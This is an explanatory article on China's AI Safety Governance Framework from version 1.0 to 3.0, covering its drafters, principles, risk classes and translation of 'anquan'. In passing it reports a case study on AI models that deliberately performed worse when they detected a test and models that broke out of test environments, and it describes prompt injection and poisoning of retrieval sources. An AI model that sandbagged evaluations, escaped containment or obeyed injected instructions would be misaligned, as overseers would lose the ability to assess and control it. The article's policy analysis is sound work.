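# China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from Version 1.0 (2024) to Version 3.0 (2026)

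## What the framework is and who writes it

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It sorts those risks into classes, pairs them with countermeasures and includes advice for the people who develop, supply and use AI systems. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0, the current text, on 14 September 2026. All three came out during China Cybersecurity Week, an annual public-awareness campaign.

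The framework is non-binding, but it has influence through the standards and rules that others build on it. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, that the standards on labelling AI-generated content, which TC260 had planned as part of carrying out version 1.0, were in effect about a year after that version's release.

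### What the document contains

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains the Chinese text followed by an English translation. It opens with five principles, including a commitment to keep AI under human control, and then sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from the model, algorithm, data or computing infrastructure itself. Application risks arise when people use, misuse or abuse AI. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics.

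The next part covers technical countermeasures, which engineers can apply to a model, its data or the machines it runs on. The governance measures that follow are for regulators, firms and industry bodies to carry out. They include legal rules, safety assessment and regulatory "sandboxes", controlled settings in which a firm can try out a new product under supervision. The last part gives practical guidelines. Three appendices cover how to grade risks, how to manage AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) and the principles of trustworthy AI.

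A table at the end of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) pairs risks with remedies. One row concerns poor annotation. If the people who label training data lack clear rules or make mistakes, the model that learns from it may become biased. The technical countermeasure is to use accurate and diverse data from legitimate sources and to filter out wrong or biased data. The governance measure is better regulations on AI data security and personal information. Under the guidelines, developers should also improve how they sample and test training data.

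The technical measures fit specific risks more closely than the governance measures do. Version 1.0 lists thirteen application risks, from phishing emails to the manufacture of weapons, and all thirteen share one block of five governance measures, such as training more specialists and international exchange. The governance column would therefore give a regulator little help in choosing a measure for a particular risk.

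In version 1.0, TC260 arranged the guidelines by role, with separate lists for developers of models and algorithms, service providers, users in key sectors such as government departments, and general users. In version 2.0, the drafters reorganised the guidelines around the life cycle of an AI system, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. Version 3.0 keeps that order, from research and development through deployment and operation to use. A company that trains a model and also runs a chatbot on it will therefore find relevant advice in several places.

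The document has also grown, from 26 pages in the English text of version 1.0, not counting its closing table, to about 80 in the English half of version 3.0.

### The bodies behind it

TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, drafts China's national cybersecurity standards and many of its AI standards. The framework's cover places TC260 under the Standardization Administration of China, the state agency for standards, but the political direction comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). TC260 credits the CAC's guidance in the preface to version 3.0. Sheehan and Singer call the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, and describe TC260 as an organisation under it.

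So the CAC, which writes binding rules for AI services, also steers this non-binding framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, argues that the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI, and that yearly updates to the framework let it keep its influence through TC260's technical standing. This is an outside interpretation of the CAC's motives, but it fits the framework's annual releases.

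TC260 led the drafting of version 1.0 and gathered views from across the AI field. CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, which normally handles cyber incidents, organised the drafting of version 2.0. According to the CAC's announcement, which Geopolitechs translates in full, CNCERT/CC brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, and the result was released as a TC260 technical document.

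TC260 organised the work on version 3.0 itself. The official release notice on the Xinhua news agency's website, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two participants: the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a research institute, and the CAC's own data and technology support centre. The notice does not name CNCERT/CC, but it may still have taken part, since the notice also mentions other institutes and firms without naming them.

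Sheehan and Singer report that the contributors acknowledged in version 2.0 include the most influential technical organisations close to the government, as well as leading research laboratories, universities and companies, among them Alibaba and Huawei. Both companies develop AI models, so some of the companies the framework advises also helped to write it. The South Korean news site OhmyNews reports in *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* that 26 institutes, universities and firms contributed to version 3.0. The lists of contributors don't show who argued for which clause or whose arguments were rejected.

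In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state broadcaster's report, staff of the two bodies in the release notice explained what they think matters in the new edition. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre said China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak model guardrails. He also said it needs better coordination where AI risks overlap with data security and personal information protection. Wang's remarks are useful because he is part of the drafting group and acknowledges that some of the testing the framework relies on does not yet exist. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-layer assessment system in which firms assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

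Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is primarily a domestic document, although two facts suggest a foreign audience. TC260 presented version 1.0 as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal of October 2023, and every edition has an official English translation. Sheehan and Singer note that version 2.0 appeared at Cybersecurity Week, a thoroughly Chinese event, a week before a United Nations General Assembly where China promoted a different AI initiative. They also note that the clearest effect of the first edition was a programme of Chinese standards. The second point is stronger, because a text meant only for diplomacy would hardly need a standards programme.

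### What each edition added

TC260 revises the framework because the technology keeps changing. Version 2.0 followed a year in which powerful open-weight models spread around the world. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Chinese developers have promoted such models, as Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* notes, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their leading models private. A developer cannot recall copies of the parameters after releasing them. Sheehan and Singer regard Version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks this creates.

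Version 3.0 responds to the rise of agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input, using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or another application. In the preface, TC260 describes a shift from AI that answers questions to AI that performs tasks. When an agent makes an error, it may delete a file or send a payment rather than just give a wrong answer, as a chatbot would.

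Wen Yuheng, a law professor whom OhmyNews cites on the drafting, identifies the same main change from version 2.0 to 3.0, but also includes robots. Version 3.0 gives agents and "embodied" AI (AI in machines that act in the physical world) separate headings among the application risks. It also has boxed case studies, which version 1.0 did not.

A third term, frontier risk, comes from the international debate. It refers to large-scale dangers from the most capable models, chiefly their misuse for weapons, their use in cyberattacks and the loss of human control over them. Lists of these risks differ slightly. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological harm, and loss of control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), adds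 harmful manipulation. TC260 has no category called frontier risk, so its position on these dangers is spread across several headings.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Drafting bodies | TC260, with input from the AI field | CNCERT/CC as organiser, for TC260 | TC260 as organiser, with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology support centre and others |
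| Principles | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Risk classes | 2: inherent, application | 3: inherent, application, derivative | 3: inherent, application, derivative |
| Appendices | None; a closing table matches risks to measures | Risk grading; trustworthy AI | Risk grading; agent risk management; trustworthy AI |
| Main addition | First edition | Derivative risks and five risk levels | Separate treatment of agents and embodied AI |

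The contents page of version 1.0 lists two classes of risk, "AI's inherent safety risks" and "Safety risks in AI applications". Geopolitechs counts derivative risks as a third class in that version, but SESEC confirms that this class was added in version 2.0.

The mistake is understandable. In version 1.0, TC260 did cover some risks that it later moved to the derivative class, including disruption to employment and AI escaping human control, but it listed them as "ethical risks" within the application class. Other examples that Geopolitechs attributes to version 1.0, such as data centres' electricity use and students losing creativity through reliance on AI, are not in its list of risks. The commentary seems to have applied the 2025 classification to the 2024 text.

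### Safety or security

The translator chose "Safety" in the English title for the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese author need not distinguish between them. English speakers who work on AI tend to use "safety" for preventing harm that a system causes by failing or behaving in unintended ways, and "security" for protection against adversaries such as hackers, thieves or foreign states.

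Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and they have not agreed. TC260 put "safety" on the cover, and the law firm DLA Piper kept it in *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). Mark (2024), a lawyer at Haynes Boone, used "security" in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. The state newspaper China Daily (2024) likewise wrote of a framework on "artificial intelligence security".

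Official English also switches between "security" and "safety" within a single text. In the opening lines of version 1.0, TC260 calls for "equal emphasis on development and security" and, almost immediately, for the prevention of "AI safety risks". The Chinese text of version 3.0 repeats both phrases, with *anquan* in each. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports a September 2026 statement in which a Foreign Ministry spokesman spoke of equal emphasis on AI development and security and also used the framework's official name, which contains "safety".

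The choice between "safety" and "security" in the title changes what an English reader expects to find. Someone who opens an "AI safety" framework may expect to read about unreliable models and runaway systems. The framework covers both, but TC260 also lists foreign export controls on chips as an inherent risk of AI. Under "information and content safety", version 1.0 includes threats to "ideological security", a Communist Party concern that few Western researchers would consider a safety issue. Someone who opens an "AI security" framework may expect censorship and cyber defence, and skip the passages on biased algorithms, invented facts and AI that tries to seize control from humans.

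For this reason, the words "safety" on the cover and "security" in a law firm's translation are both poor evidence of whether the drafters share the concerns of Western AI safety researchers. Readers have to judge that from the framework's clauses.

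## The governing principles and their origins

TC260 opens the framework with a short set of principles. Much of their language comes from three earlier Chinese documents: a set of principles from 2019, a code of ethics from 2021 and the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023.

### The 2019 principles

On 17 June 2019 a Chinese expert committee, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, published eight principles for everyone involved in developing AI. The official English version is *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Ministry of Science and Technology had established the committee, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), and Liu's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019) gives the date as February 2019. The ministry had also led China's 2017 national AI development plan. The framework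 comes from the CAC and TC260, in a different part of the government, so the wording it shares with the 2019 principles is more a sign of common official language than of common authors.

DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives the eight principles in full. In brief:

- **Harmony and friendliness:** AI should serve human well-being and conform to human values.
- **Fairness and justice:** developers should remove bias from data, algorithms and products.
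- **Inclusivity and sharing:** AI should be environmentally friendly, narrow regional gaps and avoid data monopolies.
- **Respect for privacy:** people should know how others use their data and have a choice about it.
- **Safety and controllability:** people should be able to understand, check and manage AI systems.
- **Shared responsibility:** developers, users and those who benefit from AI should each have defined responsibilities.
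- **Open collaboration:** countries and disciplines should work together, with respect for each country's own approach.
- **Agile governance:** rules and methods should change as the technology does.

The committee's fifth principle is *anquan kekong* (安全可控), usually translated as "safe and controllable". In 2019 this meant a set of engineering qualities. The committee wanted AI systems to become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and eventually open to audit, supervision and tracing. It also wanted them to withstand tampering, and China to build up the ability to assess their safety. The clause does not mention systems that resist their own operators. "Controllable" meant roughly that staff could see what was happening and correct it, as they can in a chemical plant.

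The committee called for agile governance because AI changes faster than legislation. It asked regulators to promote innovation while looking for and resolving risks, and to keep updating their technical tools and management methods throughout the life of a product. It also set the task of researching and anticipating the risks of increasingly advanced AI. The 2019 text therefore treats future dangers as a subject for research and leaves them out of its definition of control.

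### The 2021 norms and the 2023 initiative

The same committee issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI on 25 September 2021. China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021) describes them as a way to elaborate and implement the 2019 principles. The norms apply to people and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI. They contain 18 specific requirements and six basic ones: improve human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy, strengthen accountability, and raise ethical literacy.

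The fourth requirement pairs "controllable" with "trustworthy", as TC260 later did in the framework's fifth principle. Three of the six requirements from 2021 also reappear in a trial guideline on AI ethics reviews that ten government departments issued in 2026. People's Daily Online's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the reviews are to focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness.

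The Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, differs in that it sets out how China thinks states should behave. It calls on countries to adopt a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" view of security and to give development and security equal emphasis. TC260 copied both phrases almost word for word into the opening of version 1.0, and both remain in version 3.0. The initiative also includes the "people-centred" approach and the idea of "AI for good".

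The initiative also calls on anyone who supplies AI products to another country to respect its sovereignty, obey its laws and accept its jurisdiction. The ministry opposes using a technological lead to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order. TC260 added this objection to its list of risks in version 1.0. The clause on "cognitive warfare", the use of AI to spread propaganda and false content, warns of interference in the same three things.

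### Four principles, then five

The table compares the four principles of version 1.0 with the five of version 3.0. Some of the changes, including the fifth principle and the grading of risks, date from version 2.0.

| Principle | Version 1.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety | Encourage innovation; act in time on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights | Adds regulatory sandboxes, room for error, a safety "bottom line" and risks to human survival and development |
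| Agile governance | Follow trends in AI, identify risks and adjust measures quickly | Adds grading by setting, intelligence and scale, with measures to match the grade |
| Integrate technology and management | Combine both, and give developers, providers and users their own responsibilities | Largely the same |
| Openness and cooperation | Share best practices and set up open platforms | Names the World AI Cooperation Organization; calls for countries to coordinate strategies, rules and standards |
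| Trustworthy application and preventing loss of control | None | Names agents that go out of control; calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

Agile governance and open cooperation come from the 2019 list, and shared responsibility is now part of the third principle. Fairness and privacy are no longer separate principles. TC260 mentions a fair and transparent AI ecosystem in its opening lines and otherwise treats bias and data leaks as risks to manage. The two texts differ because the 2019 committee mainly described what good AI would be like, while TC260 describes how to govern AI.

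The fifth principle gave more prominence to the risk of losing human control over AI, which version 1.0 had listed last among the ethical risks. Two Chinese scholars explained the change in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called it a "major leap" because the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology said the principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development.

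The CAC published Wang's commentary on its website, so it is good evidence of how the regulator wants people to understand the principle. It is weaker evidence of how much effect the principle will have.

President Xi Jinping has since used the same language, telling a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Two months later, TC260 ended the fifth principle of version 3.0 with almost the same words. Hong had described the principle in similar terms in 2025, so Xi was probably endorsing a position that the specialists had already worked out.

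### What version 3.0 changed

The first principle changed the most, and TC260 strengthened both halves of it. On innovation, version 3.0 calls for regulators to actively use sandboxes and similar arrangements where they can control the risk, and for new products to have room for mistakes and corrections. OhmyNews reports that the sandboxes have entry standards for each sector and conditions under which participants are exempt from liability. Such exemptions matter to companies because a supervised trial is much less attractive if every error can lead to a penalty.

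On safety, version 1.0 promised "every effort" and timely action on three kinds of risk, the gravest being risks to national security. In version 3.0, TC260 calls for strictly holding the safety bottom line and adds risks that endanger human survival and development. Hong's account of the fifth principle shows that this concern was already part of the discussion around version 2.0. Version 3.0 notably places it in the general principle that covers all AI development.

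TC260 also added catastrophic risk to the opening paragraph. It commits only to studying guidelines that different parties could agree on for such risks. It does not claim that such guidelines exist, and it gives no date for them.

The opening of version 1.0 included commitments to safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests, and to protect the legitimate rights of citizens and organisations. The opening of version 3.0 includes neither, although its first principle still covers the public's rights and national security, and sovereignty appears in an appendix.

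In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 makes the older phrase *anquan kekong* ("safe and controllable") part of the guiding principle for the whole document. The phrase has widened in meaning since 2019 and now covers a concern that an audit could not settle. In the same preface, TC260 describes models that have begun to improve themselves and asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

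### The appendix on trustworthy AI

The appendix "Fundamental principles for trustworthy AI" first appeared in version 2.0 and runs to about two pages of Chinese in version 3.0. It covers what makes an AI system trustworthy, whereas the five governing principles mostly cover how regulators and companies should do their work.

The 2025 text lists human control first. Sheehan and Singer quote this item, under which people should build human control into the critical stages of an AI system so that humans keep the final decision. For example, a bank employee would be able to overrule an AI system that refused a loan application. Jiang adds that the appendix requires value alignment, meaning that an AI system's behaviour should fit human values. According to Hong, "trustworthy AI" is an international concept, and China adopted the term in response to an existing consensus.

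According to OhmyNews, the principles of trustworthy AI in the version 3.0 appendix also include political ones, such as respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The article is a foreign commentary that paraphrases the clauses briefly, so their exact scope is uncertain. However, it correctly describes another unusual clause, which lists foreign export controls as an inherent risk, and that is some reason to believe it here.

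Respect for sovereignty goes back to the 2023 initiative. Judging by its wording, the clause on taking sides probably concerns countries that face pressure to choose between American and Chinese technology. Neither clause describes a property that an engineer could test. Tests of a model can show whether an operator is able to stop it, but not whether a government felt free to buy it. "Trustworthy" in the appendix therefore covers the conduct of states as well as the behaviour of machines.

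Preventing loss of control is one of the five governing principles, and keeping the final decision in human hands was the first item in the 2025 appendix. OhmyNews therefore oversimplifies when it concludes that Americans fear AI escaping from humans, while China fears AI escaping from the order of state and society.

### When the principles conflict

In its opening paragraph, version 3.0 gives development and security equal emphasis, calls the innovative development of AI the "first priority" (第一要务), and makes preventing and defusing risks the starting point and ultimate goal. All three statements were already in version 1.0. They conflict when someone has to make a decision, because development cannot rank first and also be equal to security.

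Suppose a company builds an agent that runs water-treatment plants. Early trials suggest that it saves money and catches leaks sooner than human operators. It might also fail in a way that contaminates a city's water, and nobody has measured how likely that is. An official could cite the first priority and the inclusive attitude to new technology to justify approving the product, or the bottom line to justify stopping it.

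The two phrases can be reconciled, because a bottom line in Chinese official language is a minimum below which nobody may fall. On this reading, development is the aim, but safety limits how people may pursue it and takes priority whenever a product crosses that limit. This reading fits version 3.0 best, since TC260 says people must hold the line "strictly" and names no benefit that would justify crossing it. The fifth principle is just as firm, so the case for refusal would be even stronger if the plant's staff could not stop the agent.

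But the reading does not decide the water case, because nobody knows whether the agent crosses the limit, and TC260 does not specify in the principles who bears the burden of proof. The product waits if the company must show that the risk is acceptable, but goes on sale if the regulator must show that it is unacceptable. The promise of "timely" measures does not settle this either, since acting before the release or after the first warning signs could count as timely.

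The principles do offer a procedure. Officials can grade the agent by its setting, intelligence and scale without statistics on past failures. They can then allow a sandbox trial, perhaps at one plant with human operators ready to take over, which would supply some of the missing evidence.

This works as long as any harm during the trial stays small and reversible, so it would not work for an open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall. It is also less reliable for the most capable systems. In a boxed case study in version 3.0, TC260 cites reports of models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and of models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems.

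Outside the text, the balance has tended to favour development. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice, though they thought the growing technical detail might be a sign that safety was starting to count for more. Version 3.0 has stronger language on safety than version 1.0, but development is still the first priority. In September 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesman promised equal emphasis on development and security and spoke of a "bottom line of security", ETV Bharat reports, but he did not say which would prevail. The official with the water-treatment agent could defend either decision from the principles alone, and would have to look to the water sector's rules for an answer.

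## The three classes of risk

In version 3.0, TC260 bases each class of risk on a different description of AI. As an information technology, AI consists of models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and the environment they run in. The inherent risks are the defects and weak points that these inevitably have. As a tool for raising productivity, AI is open to misuse, abuse and malicious use, which TC260 treats as application risks. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, AI disturbs social structures, the natural environment, culture and ethics, and may escape human control. TC260 classes these effects as derivative risks, called "secondary" risks in one heading of the official English version.

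The classes differ in what has to go wrong. Contaminated training data is an inherent risk even if the model is never deployed. A fraudster using a sound model to write convincing letters is an application risk. A sound model that nobody misuses may still put translators out of work, which TC260 would count as a derivative risk.

### Inherent risks

Version 1.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) listed thirteen inherent risks in three groups: models and algorithms, data, and AI systems. Version 3.0 separates models from algorithms and replaces "AI systems" with computing infrastructure and its operating environment. It lists seventeen entries in four groups.

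| Source of the flaw | Version 1.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Theft and tampering; unreliable output; adversarial attack | Hallucination; unreliable safety mechanisms; injection attacks; behaviour that departs from expectations |
| Algorithm | Poor explainability; bias; weak robustness | The same three |
| Data | Illegal collection and use; improper or poisoned content; poor annotation; leakage | Improper content; unclear origin; poor annotation; poisoning; improper handling; false information about individuals; flawed synthetic data |
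| Systems or infrastructure | Defects and backdoors; computing infrastructure; supply chain | Computing power; software components; supply chain |

The algorithm entries, which include explainability and robustness, have hardly changed. Explainability is a problem because deep-learning systems learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so engineers may be unable to trace the cause of a failure. A robust system keeps working when conditions change or someone interferes with it, so a driving system that works in sunshine but fails in fog is not robust.

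Hallucination is output that a model has made up or that doesn't match reality. TC260 explains that models approximate a complex world from limited data and make decisions statistically, so they can't be absolutely reliable. In an injection attack, someone hides malicious instructions in the input to steer the model past its safeguards. The adversarial attacks in version 1.0 are similar, but the attacker makes subtle changes to the input, such as editing an image so that the model misreads it.

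TC260 criticizes the safety mechanisms of both closed and open-weight models. The developer of a closed model sets the rules alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them, nor can users adjust them. With an open-weight model, other people can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. The criticism therefore applies to leading American models as well as to China's open ones.

The data group has grown the most, from four entries to seven. One addition concerns synthetic data, which AI models generate and developers use for training. If developers mix it in without filtering, the new model may drift from the real world, lose rare information and accumulate old errors. Intellectual property is now less prominent. Version 1.0 listed infringing material as improper training data, while the data entries in version 3.0 refer only to a failure to ensure that sources are lawful.

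The infrastructure entries cover the hardware and software that the model runs on. An attacker who exploits a fault in a chip or in the platform that distributes computing jobs could steal a model's parameters or hijack its training. TC260 now also includes the plug-ins and skills that agents use among the components that may be defective.

### Application risks

In version 1.0, TC260 sorted the application risks into four domains:

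- **Cyberspace:** harmful content; unlabelled AI output that misleads people or fools face and voice recognition; staff who enter confidential data into AI services; automated cyberattacks; and flaws that spread when developers build on an existing model.
- **Real world:** failures in fields such as finance, energy, transport and medicine; help with crime; and help with weapons.
- **Cognition:** narrowly personalised information and "cognitive warfare".
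- **Ethics:** discrimination and a widening "intelligence divide" between regions; disruption of the social order; and AI that humans can no longer control.

The ethics category combined different kinds of risk, which may be why it was later changed. Discrimination can harm one person in a single decision, while a change in the social order affects even people who have never used the product.

The new headings in version 3.0 classify risks differently, either by kind of system (agents and embodied AI) or by field of harm (the impact on cybersecurity). The entries on agents follow the parts of an agent: identity and permissions, planning, tools and memory.

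In an interview in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television report on the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, Wen Yuheng explained why agents and robots received their own headings. People used to bring their behaviour and information from the physical world into virtual space, he said, but an agent's actions in virtual space can now affect physical society.

In the embodied AI entries, glare or a false signal can distort what a robot perceives, and a hallucinated decision can then injure someone. TC260 also includes harm from close contact with machines, such as emotional dependence on a companion robot or manipulation by it. In warehouses and driverless fleets, a fault in one machine or in a shared protocol may spread to all the other machines. Version 1.0 would have divided such an accident between the cyberspace and real-world domains.

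TC260's list of cybersecurity risks includes the spread of attack skills, attacks that agents start on their own, and defences that fall behind because they rely on fixed rules and known samples. It adds that countries and organisations advance in AI at different speeds, which could upset the balance of power in cyberspace.

### Derivative risks

Version 1.0 mentioned the labour market only in its entry on social order. TC260 wrote there that AI would change the tools and relations of production, and with them traditional views of employment, fertility and education. It hardly specified what harm these changes would cause.

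In version 2.0, TC260 added that as capital, technology and data become more important in the economy, the value of labour falls and demand for traditional labour drops markedly, according to the passage Jiang quotes. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the CAC, also listed declining demand for traditional labour among the effects of AI, according to *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

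Version 2.0 covers two kinds of dependence on AI. People may become emotionally attached to products that imitate human interaction, and this attachment may then shape their behaviour. Reliance on AI tools could also weaken "independent learning, research, and creative capacity", a concern quoted by Sheehan and Singer. For example, a student who uses a chatbot for every essay may lose the ability to write essays, even if the chatbot's answers are accurate.

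The entry on research ethics concerns sensitive fields such as biology and genetics. Wang Lihong explained that AI makes these fields easier to enter, so ethics violations may become more likely. People without the training or supervision of an established laboratory could attempt work that used to require both.

TC260 blames the disorderly construction of computing infrastructure for faster consumption of electricity, land and water. Calling the construction disorderly makes the problem partly one of planning, so a government can respond by controlling where companies build data centres without asking them to train fewer models. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 also includes damage to cultural diversity and the limits that carbon neutrality sets.

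Wang Yingchun said in his commentary on version 2.0 that the new section went beyond familiar topics such as harmful content to cover social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival. The class is broad enough to include both electricity use, which can be measured today, and self-aware AI, which TC260 says nobody can rule out.

### Content, cognition and export controls

Some entries, most prominently illegal or politically sensitive content, look strange to readers who expect a technical list. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 keeps version 1.0's concern with ideological security. Because Chinese law also restricts political speech, "illegal information" covers much more than fraud or incitement to violence.

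Content control also appears in the inherent class. In version 3.0, TC260 lists the output of illegal information as the harm from both hidden malicious instructions and improper training data. An engineer who follows these entries would therefore treat a forbidden political answer as a safety failure, just as they would a leaked password.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made the political reasoning explicit in an article published the day before version 3.0. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's report *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026) quotes him as saying that hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours cheaply. He regards this as a direct threat to China's political system and ideology.

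The cognitive entries are less peculiar to China. An "information cocoon", usually called a filter bubble in English, forms when a service keeps giving people what they already like until they see little else. Cognitive warfare includes using social media bots to influence public values and what people discuss. Western governments also worry about foreign influence operations of this kind. But TC260 combines that concern with the protection of an official ideology, so the same entry could support action against a foreign bot network or domestic criticism.

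The supply-chain entry, which covers foreign export controls, fits its class least well. In Version 3.0, TC260 writes that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to maliciously block the global AI supply chain, and that this could cut off chips, software, tools and services. Version 1.0 had a similar entry that did not mention services.

There is an engineering case for counting supply chain disruption as an inherent risk. A hospital that can't replace its chips or update its software may have to run an unsafe system or switch it off, whatever the reason for the shortage. But TC260 defines inherent risks as technical defects or weak points, and a foreign government's trade policy is neither. The technical countermeasure in version 1.0 doesn't fit well either. Under it, developers should consider the security of their supply chain and repair flaws in hardware and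 software, but such repairs can't restore supplies blocked by an export ban.

Officials made the same complaint outside the framework. Wang Lihong spoke of "technological hegemony" and accused some countries of publishing misleading test reports to discredit foreign models. Chen criticised countries that restrict technology in the name of national security. The entry is probably better read as China's position in its dispute with the United States than as a finding about AI systems. TC260 doesn't object to every export control, since in version 1.0 it told developers to comply with export control requirements when they supply models abroad.

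### One case under three editions

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model and builds a health chatbot on it. The chatbot tells a patient that a dangerous combination of two drugs is safe, because someone had planted false medical claims in the data.

Under version 1.0, the case fits four entries in two classes. The poisoned training data and the unreliable output are inherent risks. The flaw that passed from the original model to the chatbot is an application risk in cyberspace. The danger to the patient is an application risk in the real world, a category in which TC260 names smart diagnosis and treatment.

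Under version 2.0, the contaminated data is still an inherent risk and the harm in use is still an application risk, but the downloaded model receives more attention. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 added the risk that defects will spread and be amplified as developers adapt open models. The derivative class doesn't cover a single wrong answer, but it would become relevant if patients in general came to depend on chatbots and lost the ability to question them.

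In version 3.0, the inherent class covers more of the case because TC260 extends the risk of poisoning from training data to the document stores, web pages and agent memories that a system consults after training. This closes a gap, since the company might have downloaded a clean model and connected it to a contaminated medical database. OhmyNews mentions a case study on "GEO poisoning", where GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web content so that AI systems will use it in their answers. A seller of a useless remedy could do this without altering the model.

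Version 3.0 also lists the inability to repair every copy of an open-weight model as an inherent risk. If the original developer removes the false claims and retrains the model, the company's old copy will still give the dangerous advice.

The patient's injury is harder to classify because the general definition of application risk in version 3.0 refers to misuse, abuse and malicious use. A patient who asks a health chatbot about drugs has done none of these, but the attacker has, so the injury can still count as an application risk. It would fit the definition much less well if the false claims had entered the data by accident.

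### Where the classes overlap

Other cases, like the health chatbot, are hard to place in a single class. Version 1.0 listed bias as an inherent risk of algorithms and discrimination as an ethical risk of their use. Version 2.0 treated emotional dependence as a derivative risk, but version 3.0 lists dependence on robots under embodied AI, an application heading. The CAC's officials don't keep strictly to the classes either. Wang Lihong described five challenges and appears to have included labour demand and research ethics under misuse and malicious use.

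Some overlap between the classes is unavoidable. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division into inherent and application risks, and traces the risks of language models to complexity inside the model and interaction with the world outside it. If this is right, many incidents require both causes, as when a model contains false medical knowledge and a patient acts on it.

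This causes few problems as long as people use the taxonomy as a checklist. It may even help, since several parties could have prevented the injury. The original developer could have screened the training data, and the chatbot company could have tested the model on known drug interactions.

Overlap matters more when someone counts incidents or assigns responsibility. One hospital might report the case as data poisoning and another as a failure of medical AI. A regulator who added up the reports could then conclude that poisoning was rare, or count a single attack twice. TC260 could reduce the problem by asking for the original cause and the final harm separately, but the classes alone don't provide for this.

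### What the taxonomy lacks

TC260 doesn't rank the risks in its taxonomy or rate their probability or severity. It sometimes uses a strong adjective, as when it calls the danger of a supply cut-off "prominent" (突出), but it gives no scale for comparing that danger with the danger of poisoned data. The health chatbot company would learn what might go wrong, but not which problem to spend money on first.

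Leaving out probabilities is defensible, because nobody has a long record of accidents involving AI agents and an invented percentage would be worse than none. But risks can be ranked without probabilities. A drafter can judge that a fatal medical error deserves attention before a badly worded annotation rule without knowing how often either happens.

Sheehan and Singer raised this question about the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. They looked for an answer in China's binding rules, which have been shaped most by the aim of controlling politically sensitive content and less by concerns about privacy, discrimination and effects on labour. Officials' own lists don't give a clear answer. Chen began with political security and Wang Lihong with technical weaknesses, but this may simply reflect their jobs.

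Risk grading is usually said to supply the judgement of severity that the three classes lack. SESEC reports that version 2.0 has five levels, from low to extremely serious. According to 央广网, version 3.0 puts more weight on matching measures to the level of risk.

This is a partial answer, because it addresses severity and lets a regulator treat a health chatbot more strictly than a program that suggests films. But the level is assigned to the whole application, so it doesn't show whether poisoned data or ordinary hallucination is the greater danger to patients who use the chatbot.

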